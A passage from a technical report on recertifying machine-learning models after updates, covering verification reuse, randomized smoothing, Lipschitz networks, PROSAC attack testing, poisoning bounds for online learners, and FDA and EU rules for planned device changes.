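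In one test, a program learned to cross a four-by-four grid without falling through holes in the ice, and then learned a second grid with the holes elsewhere. Every method mastered the second grid. When tested again on the first grid, the program trained with EWC still chose safely in 94% of the dangerous situations, but only 60% of its crossings were safe, because one bad choice makes a crossing unsafe. After ordinary retraining, 10% of crossings were safe. The program confined to the box was safe every time and reached the goal in 90% of runs.

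The box guarantees safety only on the old grid. It may contain no weights that solve the new one, and on an eight-by-eight grid the program did slightly worse on the new task than the unconstrained methods.

### When the old specification is wrong

In all these tests, the old answers stayed correct while the model learned something new. For example, a picture of a zero was still a zero after the network learned to recognise eights. Under concept drift, some old answers become wrong, so a guarantee that preserves the old answers also preserves the wrong ones.

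Suppose the right answer for the earlier model, which outputs θx, has become 1.8x. The new data correctly push θ from 1.2 toward 1.8, but the certificate stops it at 1.5. At x = 2, the model then outputs 3 instead of 3.6. Because one weight determines the output for every x, the model is also wrong where the specification allows the right answer. At x = 1, it outputs 1.5 instead of 1.8, although 1.8 is well below the limit of 3.

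The same arithmetic applies to accuracy guarantees. Suppose the right answer has changed for 30% of cases, and the certificate guarantees 90% accuracy on the old answers. The updated model can differ from the old answers in at most 10% of cases, so it must be wrong in at least 20%, however good the new data are. A spam filter with such a guarantee would have to keep delivering much of the mail its users now consider spam.

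Pham and Sun acknowledge that new data may contradict the old, which can make accuracy very low or the certificates impossible to keep. In that case, they advise training a new model from scratch. But a developer can't tell from low accuracy alone whether the specification is out of date or the region is just too small.

The right response depends on why the specification exists. If 3 is the highest pressure that a pipe can withstand, the certificate should block the update, and the operator has to change the target. If 3 was only the highest value in last year's data, the limit has no independent justification, and the operator should replace it. A guarantee of accuracy on old labelled data always lacks such a justification, so before using one, an operator should label a fresh random sample of old-style cases and check that the old answers are still right. They will be if only the mix of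 inputs has changed (pure covariate shift), and the certificate's only drawback is then that it somewhat limits what the network can learn.

### Reusing the old proof

A developer can also retrain without constraints and verify the new network afterwards, using the old proof to save time. The new network may fail, but this approach lets the developer change the specification as well.

Suppose retraining changes the 2 in the tiny network's first neuron to 2.1, and the verifier has to prove again that the output stays at or below 0.5. It reuses the old split at x = 1.5 and finds that the output is at most 0.15 in the lower half, which is within the limit. The bound in the upper half is 0.7, which is too high, so it splits that half again at 1.75 and gets bounds of 0.175 and 0.45, which complete the proof.

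*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes such a method for networks that keep the same structure. It starts from a modified version of the old proof's tree of splits and favours the kinds of split that worked well there. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reuses the reasoning within each branch. If the old network violated the property, the search starts in the branch where the violation occurred, since the new network may well fail there too. Reuse saves more time after a small correction than after a complete retraining, because the network has changed less.

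Other methods analyse the difference between two closely related networks, according to *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021). Not all incremental verification helps with updates. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), for example, reuses information between different questions about a network whose weights stay fixed.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

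All these methods depend on verifiers, which researchers compare in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The tools run on hardware of equal cost, and their developers must lock the settings before the organisers publish the final tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with bounds tighter than simple intervals (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

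The table gives some of the networks in the 2026 competition. The time limits are averages.

| Networks | Parameters | Properties to check | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
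| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

The competing teams voted on which sets of networks to include in the main part of the competition, and whoever proposed a set chose its time limits. A tool may still fail to prove many of an included set's properties in time. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers use operations that are much harder to bound. The team that proposed them had to cut the number of layers and attention heads, and the resulting networks are only about 60% accurate on ordinary photographs.

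Most of the image properties concern small changes to a single image. One benchmark covers a wider set of inputs for an aircraft taxiing network with about 200,000 parameters. It joins the network to a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two variables for changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check ranges of positions and headings, but the proof covers only images that the second network can generate.

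A proof may also not hold for the program that runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network whose output is very close to a limit may behave differently in use. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on counterexamples for this reason, but say that the result in borderline cases can still depend on how the software performs the calculation.

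## Certifying a replacement against attack

Verifiers follow every calculation inside a network, which limits them to small networks or narrow properties. For a large replacement model, an operator can instead run the model many times on noisy or attacked inputs and use statistics to bound how far off the results could be. Randomized smoothing gives this kind of guarantee for one input at a time, while the PROSAC procedure bounds how often a particular attack succeeds. Neither covers poisoned training data, so a model that keeps learning needs a separate bound for that.

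### Randomized smoothing

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every altered input within a distance of

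R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

The distance is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by 0.58, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 image by about 0.01 each, without changing the answer.

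The formula comes from the worst possible classifier, one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. No other classifier with the same probabilities can lose its majority to a smaller change. In the example, the input lies 2.33 standard deviations from that boundary, a distance of 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58, and the majority holds until the attacker has moved the input that far.

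The operator has to estimate p_A. The standard procedure picks the likely winner from a small batch of noisy copies, then uses a larger batch to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A. It assumes that all other answers go to the runner-up, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower bound is not above one half, the classifier abstains. Otherwise, the certificate holds for every change within the radius, subject to a small, stated chance that the sample overestimated p_A.

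The number of copies limits the radius even when all of them get the same answer. The table is for σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% risk of error.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that tight bounds typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. The theorem holds for any classifier, but one trained only on clean images tends to give inconsistent answers on noisy ones, which makes its radii small. Developers therefore usually train on noisy images, which can lower accuracy on clean ones. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A but hides more of the image.

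### Current certified accuracies

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy for their method than for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with a formula that treats the network as roughly linear around each input, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. They offer a theoretical justification, but the result needs some caution because the certificate depends on how accurate that approximation is, whereas standard smoothing runs the actual network.

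Some of the best results on ImageNet have come from using a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that one such method took 52 minutes to certify a single image with 10,000 copies. They trained one network to clean and classify in a single step. It raised certified accuracy over an earlier diffusion method by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

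A developer can avoid sampling by building a network with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. If a two-class model's score is 0.6 above zero and its constant is 1, no input change smaller than 0.6, the certified radius, can change the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this certificate requires only one ordinary run of the model. Most standard networks without attention layers have such a constant, but the easily calculated limit is usually far too high. That limit is the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which makes the certified radius about a thousand times smaller than it would be with a constant of 1.

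*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that rotate or shift their inputs without stretching them, which keeps the network's Lipschitz constant at 1. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters, while LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion. At a radius of 1, it improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

This design also suits a model that needs frequent replacement. Training keeps the layers from stretching distances, so each new version has the same constant and the operator can certify its answers immediately. But the developer has to adopt the architecture from the start, whereas smoothing works with an existing classifier.

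### Recertifying a slightly changed model

A smoothed model normally needs a completely new round of sampling after its weights change. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the old samples when the new model is nearly the same. Suppose the old model gave the winning answer on at least 90% of an image's noisy copies. The operator runs the new model on some of the same copies and finds, with high confidence, that the two models disagree on at most 1% of them. The new model must then give the old answer on at least 89%. In general, if q is the upper bound on disagreement,

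new radius = σΦ⁻¹(p_A − q).

With σ = 0.25, the radius falls only from 0.32 to 0.31.

The method saves samples because a proportion near zero is easier to estimate than one near one half. For an error of half a percentage point at 99% confidence, Ugare and colleagues calculate that an operator needs 41,500 samples if the true proportion is 5% and 216,900 if it is 50%. When p_A is close to 1, subtracting q reduces the radius too much, so the method samples the new model from scratch. For example, a fall in p_A from 0.999 to 0.99 would cut the radius from 0.77 to 0.58.

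Ugare and colleagues tested this method on networks compressed by storing each weight with less precision. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, certification time fell from 2.91 hours to 0.71 hours at the same average radius. The savings on ImageNet were proportionally smaller, from 27.82 to 22.45 hours in one comparison and from 53.93 to 40.58 in another. When they removed 20% of an ImageNet network's weights, the method was slower than certifying from scratch at two of the three noise levels.

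The experiments on incremental smoothing did not include retrained models, which would probably disagree with their predecessors more often. In one of Angioni and colleagues' updates, the old and new classifiers disagreed on at least 8.45% of ordinary images, counting both the mistakes the update corrected and those it introduced. If the two models disagreed on 8% of the noisy copies in the example, the radius would fall from 0.32 to 0.23. The method also certifies only the old model's answer, so an image whose label the retraining corrected would get no certificate. Incremental smoothing is therefore much better suited to compressing a model than to replacing one that has deteriorated.

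### Certifying how often an attack succeeds

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) certifies an upper limit on the success rate of a specified attack, and works on ordinary classifiers without smoothing. An attack succeeds if the model labels the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly. A model is (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test for an attack success rate of at most α, and a model with a higher true rate would have at most a ζ chance of passing.

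The operator cannot know which settings an attacker will choose, such as the number and size of the attack's steps, so the rate must stay below α for every combination of settings on a fixed list. Every combination uses the same limit on how much an image can change. The operator sets this limit in advance, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image entirely.

The test has four steps:

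1. The operator collects a calibration set, a random sample of labelled cases from the data the model will receive, none of them used in training.
2. They attack every case with one combination of settings and count the successes.
3. They calculate a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of so few successes if the true rate were above α.
4. They repeat this for other settings and keep the largest p-value. If it is at most ζ, they declare the model safe.

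Suppose the worst settings found cause 60 errors in 1,000 cases, and the allowed error rate is 10%. The observed rate is 4 percentage points below the limit, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.04²), or about 0.04. This is below ζ = 0.05, so the model passes. PROSAC uses a tighter formula, which gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the same result. At this ζ, Hoeffding's formula would allow up to 61 errors and PROSAC's about 80.

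The threshold can stay the same however many settings are checked, because the model has to pass with all of them. An operator who tested ten models and kept whichever passed would need a stricter threshold, because each model would be another chance of a lucky result.

Trying every combination of settings on a large network takes too long, so PROSAC searches for the worst ones with Bayesian optimization, which can miss them. A statistical model predicts the p-value for untried settings, and the search next tries settings where the prediction is high or very uncertain. Because the search is imperfect, the full guarantee requires comparing the p-value it finds with a threshold below ζ. In a test with 100 combinations, few enough to check them all, the search eventually gave a higher p-value than the true maximum, which errs on the side of caution.

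Feng and colleagues used PROSAC to test nine image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images, with α = 10% and ζ = 5%. The classifiers were residual networks (ResNets), which combine local patterns in an image, and vision transformers, which compare distant parts of it directly. The transformers were generally safer than the ResNets, and within each family the larger models were safer than the smaller ones. Training on adversarial examples made models safer but less accurate on ordinary images. Attackers who could see a model's weights did more damage, with smaller changes to the images, than those who could only query the model.

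The definition of success leaves out cases that the model already gets wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label would pass with any α, because no attack can change its answer. An operator comparing replacements should therefore add each model's error on ordinary images to the error an attack can cause. If a model mislabels 15% of ordinary images and an attack makes it mislabel at most another 10%, its error under that attack is at most 25%, plus a statistical margin for the 15% estimate.

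PROSAC gives a statistical certificate only for the attacks tested, so a better attack could still succeed, whereas smoothing covers every change within its radius, whatever method produced it. Feng and colleagues suggest that PROSAC could help companies meet the robustness requirements of the EU's AI Act, but passing it is not regulatory certification.

### Bounding poison in a model that keeps learning

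Certificates against poisoning usually assume that the attacker corrupts a fixed dataset before training begins. A malware author or a hostile user of a language model can instead watch each update and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the harm such an attacker can do.

In their setting, the model updates its weights θ after every new example z. With a fixed probability, such as 5%, the example comes from the attacker, who knows the whole history of the model and may submit anything within stated limits. Otherwise it comes from an unchanging distribution of genuine data. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of some harm ℓ(θ), for example the model's loss on genuine cases. For any function λ of the weights, this average is at most

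max over θ and the attacker's z of [average λ(θ′) − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ)],

where θ′ denotes the weights after the next update.

The proof adds up the changes in λ over time. If the total in brackets never exceeds B, the harm at each step is at most B plus the expected fall in λ during that step. Over many steps, the rises and falls in λ cancel except for the difference between its first and last values. Divided by the number of steps, that difference approaches zero, so the average harm is at most B. Finding a λ that makes B small is the difficult part.

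For example, a website estimates the average of users' ratings, which run from 0 to 1. Each new rating z moves the estimate θ by η(z − θ), where η is a small step size. The attacker submits 5% of the ratings and wants the estimate as high as possible, so ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expected change in λ is the average new rating minus θ, and adding ℓ(θ) leaves just the average new rating. If genuine ratings average 0.2 and the attacker always submits 1, this is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. No strategy can push the long-run average estimate higher, even if the attacker sees the current estimate before submitting each rating.

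Bose and colleagues derive usable bounds for estimating averages with a squared error and for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, as the simple spam filter did. They use the bound to design the learning rule. Strong regularization, which keeps weights small, or deliberately added noise can limit an attacker's influence but may also make the model less accurate. Since the future data are unknown, the developer chooses settings that keep both the ordinary loss and the certified harm low on similar tasks. In one test, the researchers chose settings on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then used those settings to train a model to distinguish 1 from 7.

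In experiments with linear image classifiers, the attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data. The researchers tried two attacks that follow the model's gradients and one that flips labels, and all three did less harm than the bound allowed. They also trained a linear model to predict how helpful or correct people would find a chatbot's answers. Poorly chosen settings left that model open to attack, while settings chosen with the certificate gave smaller bounds on the harm.

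Yudin and colleagues poisoned malware detectors by altering 2% to 5% of their harmless training data, a similar level, but this certificate would not have protected the detectors. The certificate's developers leave neural networks to future work. In the image tests, the bound also applied to average loss on genuine data, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. The certificate is a proof, but for classification it assumes that genuine examples come from a known, finite set. Extending it to new examples would also need a statistical margin.

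### Whether certified robustness means security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. They focus on certificates for individual inputs, such as those from smoothing. The certified radius is a distance within which the model's answer is guaranteed not to change, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The answer may be wrong, and the input may already be the product of an attack. They give the example of a classifier that always returns the same class with a probability of 0.75. Smoothing would certify every input, although most of the answers would be wrong.

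An operator therefore cannot tell from a certificate whether an image is genuine. Cullen and colleagues say that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable information. Attackers can also use published radii to rule out areas where adversarial examples cannot exist and search elsewhere, so the researchers advise showing certificates only to trusted people.

A certificate covers only one measure of distance. The ℓ2 radius of 0.58 in the first example guarantees that the prediction will not change if every colour value in a small photograph changes by up to about 2.7 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacker in Angioni and colleagues' tests could change every value by 8, which can amount to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Rotating or shifting an image can produce an even larger distance, though a person would hardly notice the change. This kind of certificate also does not cover backdoors or theft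 of the model.

Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. To the objection that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, they answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, which could leave the whole system less secure. To the objection that researchers write for technical users and are not responsible for what the public expects, they answer that technical users also need the limits stated clearly, and that people without a technical background will eventually rely on these claims.

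Defenders of certification can argue that certified accuracy lets an operator compare two possible replacements, even though neither model can detect which incoming images are hostile. Developers measure certified accuracy on labelled data and count only correct answers, so a model that gives every image the same label would score badly. If a model classifies 70% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, an attacker limited to that distance cannot push its accuracy on the test set below 70%, apart from the small sampling risk.

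The objection about attacked inputs also depends on how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose an incoming image has a certified radius of 0.58 and the attacker can move images by at most 0.5. The original image then lies within the certified region, so the attack did not change the label. An attack could have caused a wrong label on this image only by moving it at least 0.58. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers with a known limit. The dispute is therefore largely about whether real attackers have such a limit, and those who cropped and blurred phishing pages did not keep to any ℓ2 limit.

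Certificates also tend to understate how well a model withstands the attacks people try. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a smoothed detector's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap to a cautious bound based on only 200 noisy copies. Weak attacks may also explain part of it, since the researchers designed the altered traffic to fool a different model.

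Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate should not replace other defences or be used to detect attacks. Their argument is a weaker reason for an operator to ignore certified accuracy when choosing between two replacements, provided the certified changes resemble those an attacker could make.

### How drift weakens each guarantee

A smoothing certificate computed for a new input remains valid under drift, because it concerns only that input and the current model. But the certified accuracy that justified the replacement was measured on older test data. If new images are unlike the training data, the model's predictions on noisy copies of them may become less consistent, which shrinks the certified radii and makes the model abstain more often. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives indirect evidence of this. Denoising an image with a diffusion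 model changes it slightly, and making the classifier robust to that change significantly improved the certificates.

An operator could watch for shrinking certified radii without any labels. Under concept drift, however, the radii may stay the same while the right answers change. A fraudulent message that recipients used to welcome could then keep its old label and its certificate, even though the label is now wrong.

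PROSAC depends on the calibration set resembling current data. Suppose an attack succeeds on 6% of the original kind of images and 20% of a new kind. If the new kind grows to half of all images, the success rate rises to 13%, even though the model passed a test with a 10% limit. Attackers can cause a similar failure by inventing a method the test did not include, even if the genuine images stay the same. The operator can repeat the test on fresh labelled cases, but each repetition brings another chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. Keeping that risk to 5% a year with monthly tests would require a ζ of about 0.4% per test.

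Bose and colleagues' bound assumes that genuine data never change. If the average genuine rating rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the correct limit rises from 0.24 to 0.525. An estimate of 0.4 might then reflect honest users' changed opinions, but under the old certificate it would look like the result of an attack. The bound also applies to a long-run average, so it does not limit the harm in the weeks just after a change. A learning rule that resists poisoned examples may increase that harm, because it can also respond more slowly to genuine ones.

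## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device. This regulatory certification covers the version the FDA reviewed. If the manufacturer retrains the device's model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again.

Under this rule, the old model stays authorised even if drift makes it worse, while a retrained model that would fix the problem has to wait for a review. When the FDA finalised its policy on AI updates in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change during use.

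In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and the tests that each change must pass. The plan is part of the device's original application, and if the FDA authorises it with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. An early example is cardiac ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person holding the probe. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, and the manufacturer used such a plan, according to the agency's 2021 action plan for AI software.

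The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and its 2025 reissue recommend that a plan have three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Most of the guidance is advice, but the legal limits on what a plan can cover are binding. An FDA draft proposes similar plans for medical devices in general.

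### What the plan contains

The description lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every device will get the same updates.

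The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It has four parts, and an appendix to the guidance suggests questions for each.

| Part | What the manufacturer sets out | Example of a suggested question |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new data, and keep test data away from the developers | What controls prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data? |
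| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | How will the manufacturer limit overfitting? |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance | Could a gain in one measure cause an unacceptable loss in another? |
| Update procedures | How it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device | Is there a plan to roll back an update? |

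Retraining can start on a schedule, when enough new data have accumulated, or when the manufacturer observes drift. The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together, because changes that are safe separately may not be safe in combination. For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a patient monitor's model and to support a new brand of sensor. If all the new training data came from the old sensors, the retrained model might do badly with the new ones.

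### Which changes qualify

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable:

- Better performance, for example from retraining on new data of the same kind.
- New or altered inputs, such as images from another manufacturer's scanner.
- Some changes in use, such as a specific claim for a group of patients for whom there were previously too few data.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the stated indications (the conditions and patients the device is for) are too hard to judge in advance. A change that suits one device may be too risky for another. The plan removes the need for a new application only for the changes it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

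A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize. The manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan itself. It can use a Special 510(k), a shorter form of application, to revise an existing plan but not to establish one (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*).

The law also prevents companies from getting a new device cleared by comparing it with an update that the FDA has not reviewed. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any updates under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

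### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

In one hypothetical example the FDA uses to illustrate its policy, intensive-care software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes the software catches, does not fall by more than a set margin.

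The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original software catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the new version catches at least 87%. If the new version catches 450 of 500 test episodes, the lower 95% confidence bound is about 87.5%, so it meets this requirement. If it catches 180 of 200, the observed rate is still 90%, but the bound is about 86%, so it fails. The manufacturer must also show a significant reduction in false alarms.

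If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 points of sensitivity and still pass, given large enough tests, and sensitivity would fall to 80%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest update. In this example, the second update would fail the comparison with the original because it lowers sensitivity to 86%.

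Drift complicates the comparison. Suppose the hospital's patients have changed, and the original software now catches only 80% of episodes, while a retrained version catches 86%. The retrained version passes if the manufacturer tests both versions on current patients, but fails if the pass mark is fixed at 87%. If it fails, the original software stays in use while the manufacturer seeks a new authorisation. A plan intended to deal with drift should say which comparison applies.

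In one of the FDA's scenarios, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no tests for such predictions, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application even though the retraining followed the plan.

### What the authorisation establishes

When the FDA authorises the plan, it accepts the planned changes and the method for testing them, but it does not examine each later model. The manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the new version has passed and keeps the records. If the manufacturer applies for a further change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates already made but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

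The authorisation is therefore neither a proof certificate nor a statistical certificate for the new model. The manufacturer's own test may support a statistical bound if the test cases are suitable, so the FDA asks how the manufacturer will sample patients and how it will prevent bias if it reuses test data.

The system relies heavily on the manufacturer's own procedures, so the FDA also considers whether those procedures meet its quality-system rules. Under premarket approval, its strictest route to market, it must refuse a plan if the manufacturing methods or controls break those rules. Under the 510(k) route, which compares a device with a predicate already on the market, it may refuse clearance if breaking the rules is likely to create a serious health risk.

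The rules on failed tests leave some room for judgement. A manufacturer must not release a change after an "unresolvable failure", but Baumhardt notes that the final guidance allows a retest if the failure can be resolved, for example when an investigation traces it to a cause unrelated to the plan. A retest is reasonable if a cable was loose during the test, but each retest gives an inadequate model another chance to pass. A strict plan would define in advance what justifies a retest.

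A passing average can also hide negative flips, which here are episodes that the old monitor caught and the new one misses. The FDA comes closest to checking for them when it asks about rerunning earlier patients' data on the updated model and telling users if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. A manufacturer could add a limit on negative flips to its pass marks, since it would have both versions' results anyway.

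### Devices that learn continuously

The FDA's policy covers both updates that people make and updates that software makes automatically, which it calls continuous learning. European aviation proposals, by contrast, neither allow nor forbid learning in service. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may change and discuss the plan with the agency before applying.

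The FDA also allows plans for a device to adapt separately to each hospital or patient. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions would justify a different version. Local versions may suit their patients better, but they are harder to test. If the patient monitor needs 500 unstable episodes for a test and an intensive care unit sees one a day, a purely local test takes more than 16 months. By then, the mix of patients may have changed again. The manufacturer could pool data from similar hospitals, but the result would be an average, which might not hold for any one of them.

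Frequent updates make it harder to know which version caused a problem. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will track adverse events for different updates and show users which version produced a result. It recommends that the device's label disclose the plan and describe the changes already made. The public summary of the authorisation should outline the planned changes, the tests and the required performance, although manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. A hospital can use this information to decide what to check for itself after an update.

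### Monitoring after release

The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they update a device. The 2023 draft guidance recommended "real-world monitoring", while the final version refers to post-market surveillance plans that may include it. Baumhardt thinks the new wording suggests a more formal approach, because surveillance under the international quality standard ISO 13485 includes looking for trends and using them to improve the design. However, a surveillance plan could also rely largely on complaints and reported injuries, which would miss many wrong predictions that nobody recognises as the device's fault.

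The guidance gives rollback even less attention. The last suggested question is whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". For the patient monitor, a useful answer would specify how many missed episodes trigger a rollback, who decides, and what staff should use if the earlier version is no longer safe either.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), describes what makes such monitoring difficult in practice. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by type of monitoring and type of problem, and the researchers classified excerpts from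 the papers the same way.

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which are neglected areas, from barriers, which are known obstacles. They list detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier, along with two related ones: the lack of reliable correct answers to check a system against and the effort of tracking performance over long periods. The gaps include a lack of tools for comparing models systematically and a lack of agreed methods for setting a baseline and deciding how large a departure from it should trigger action.

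These gaps matter for change control plans, which need such baselines and thresholds. A manufacturer's promise to retrain "when drift is observed" means little unless the plan sets a measure of drift and a limit. The sequential tests for the hospital risk model show that a plan can do this, though the tests need patients' outcomes. One workshop participant asked how drift monitoring is affected when it is closely linked to intervention. If every alarm leads to an update, each version may be in use too briefly to collect enough outcomes for a clear result.

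Other obstacles are organisational. Participants said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and that staff often don't know what to do when they find an anomaly. Companies that supply a model may not see how others use it, and privacy law can prevent those users from sharing their records. A device manufacturer faces the same problem when hospitals hold the outcome data it needs.

The report collects expert opinion, so it can't show how many organisations monitor their systems or how often they miss drift. It focuses on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues say the concepts apply to other machine learning. Its findings on drift and missing labels are the easiest to apply to medical devices, because the experiments on clinical models had the same problems.

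### The EU's rules for planned changes

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body before sale. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented by the first assessment do not count as substantial. The EU's medical device rules also still apply.

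The article is much less detailed than the FDA's guidance and does not list the parts of a plan or the tests an update must pass. The changed system still has to meet the Act's other requirements, including Article 15, which calls for consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to provide robustness. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

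Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain infection die without early treatment and 10% die with it. A risk model flags all these patients, staff treat them early, and 10% die. If the developer retrains the model on these outcomes without recording the treatment, its estimate of the risk of death falls to 10%. The model then stops flagging these patients if the warning threshold is 20%. If staff treat them later as a result, the death rate rises towards 40%.

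A test on recent records would not reveal this problem, because the retrained model's 10% estimate matches what happened to the treated patients. The developer has to record who received treatment and estimate the risk without it. This is difficult if staff treated nearly everyone, because the model then has few untreated patients to learn from.

Article 72 legally requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must have a monitoring plan and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, in proportion to its risks. This is stricter than the FDA's recommendation, but it doesn't solve the technical problems in NIST's report, such as late reporting by hospitals that learn outcomes late.

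These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in regulated products, including medical devices, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

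### Re-verifying certificates while a system runs

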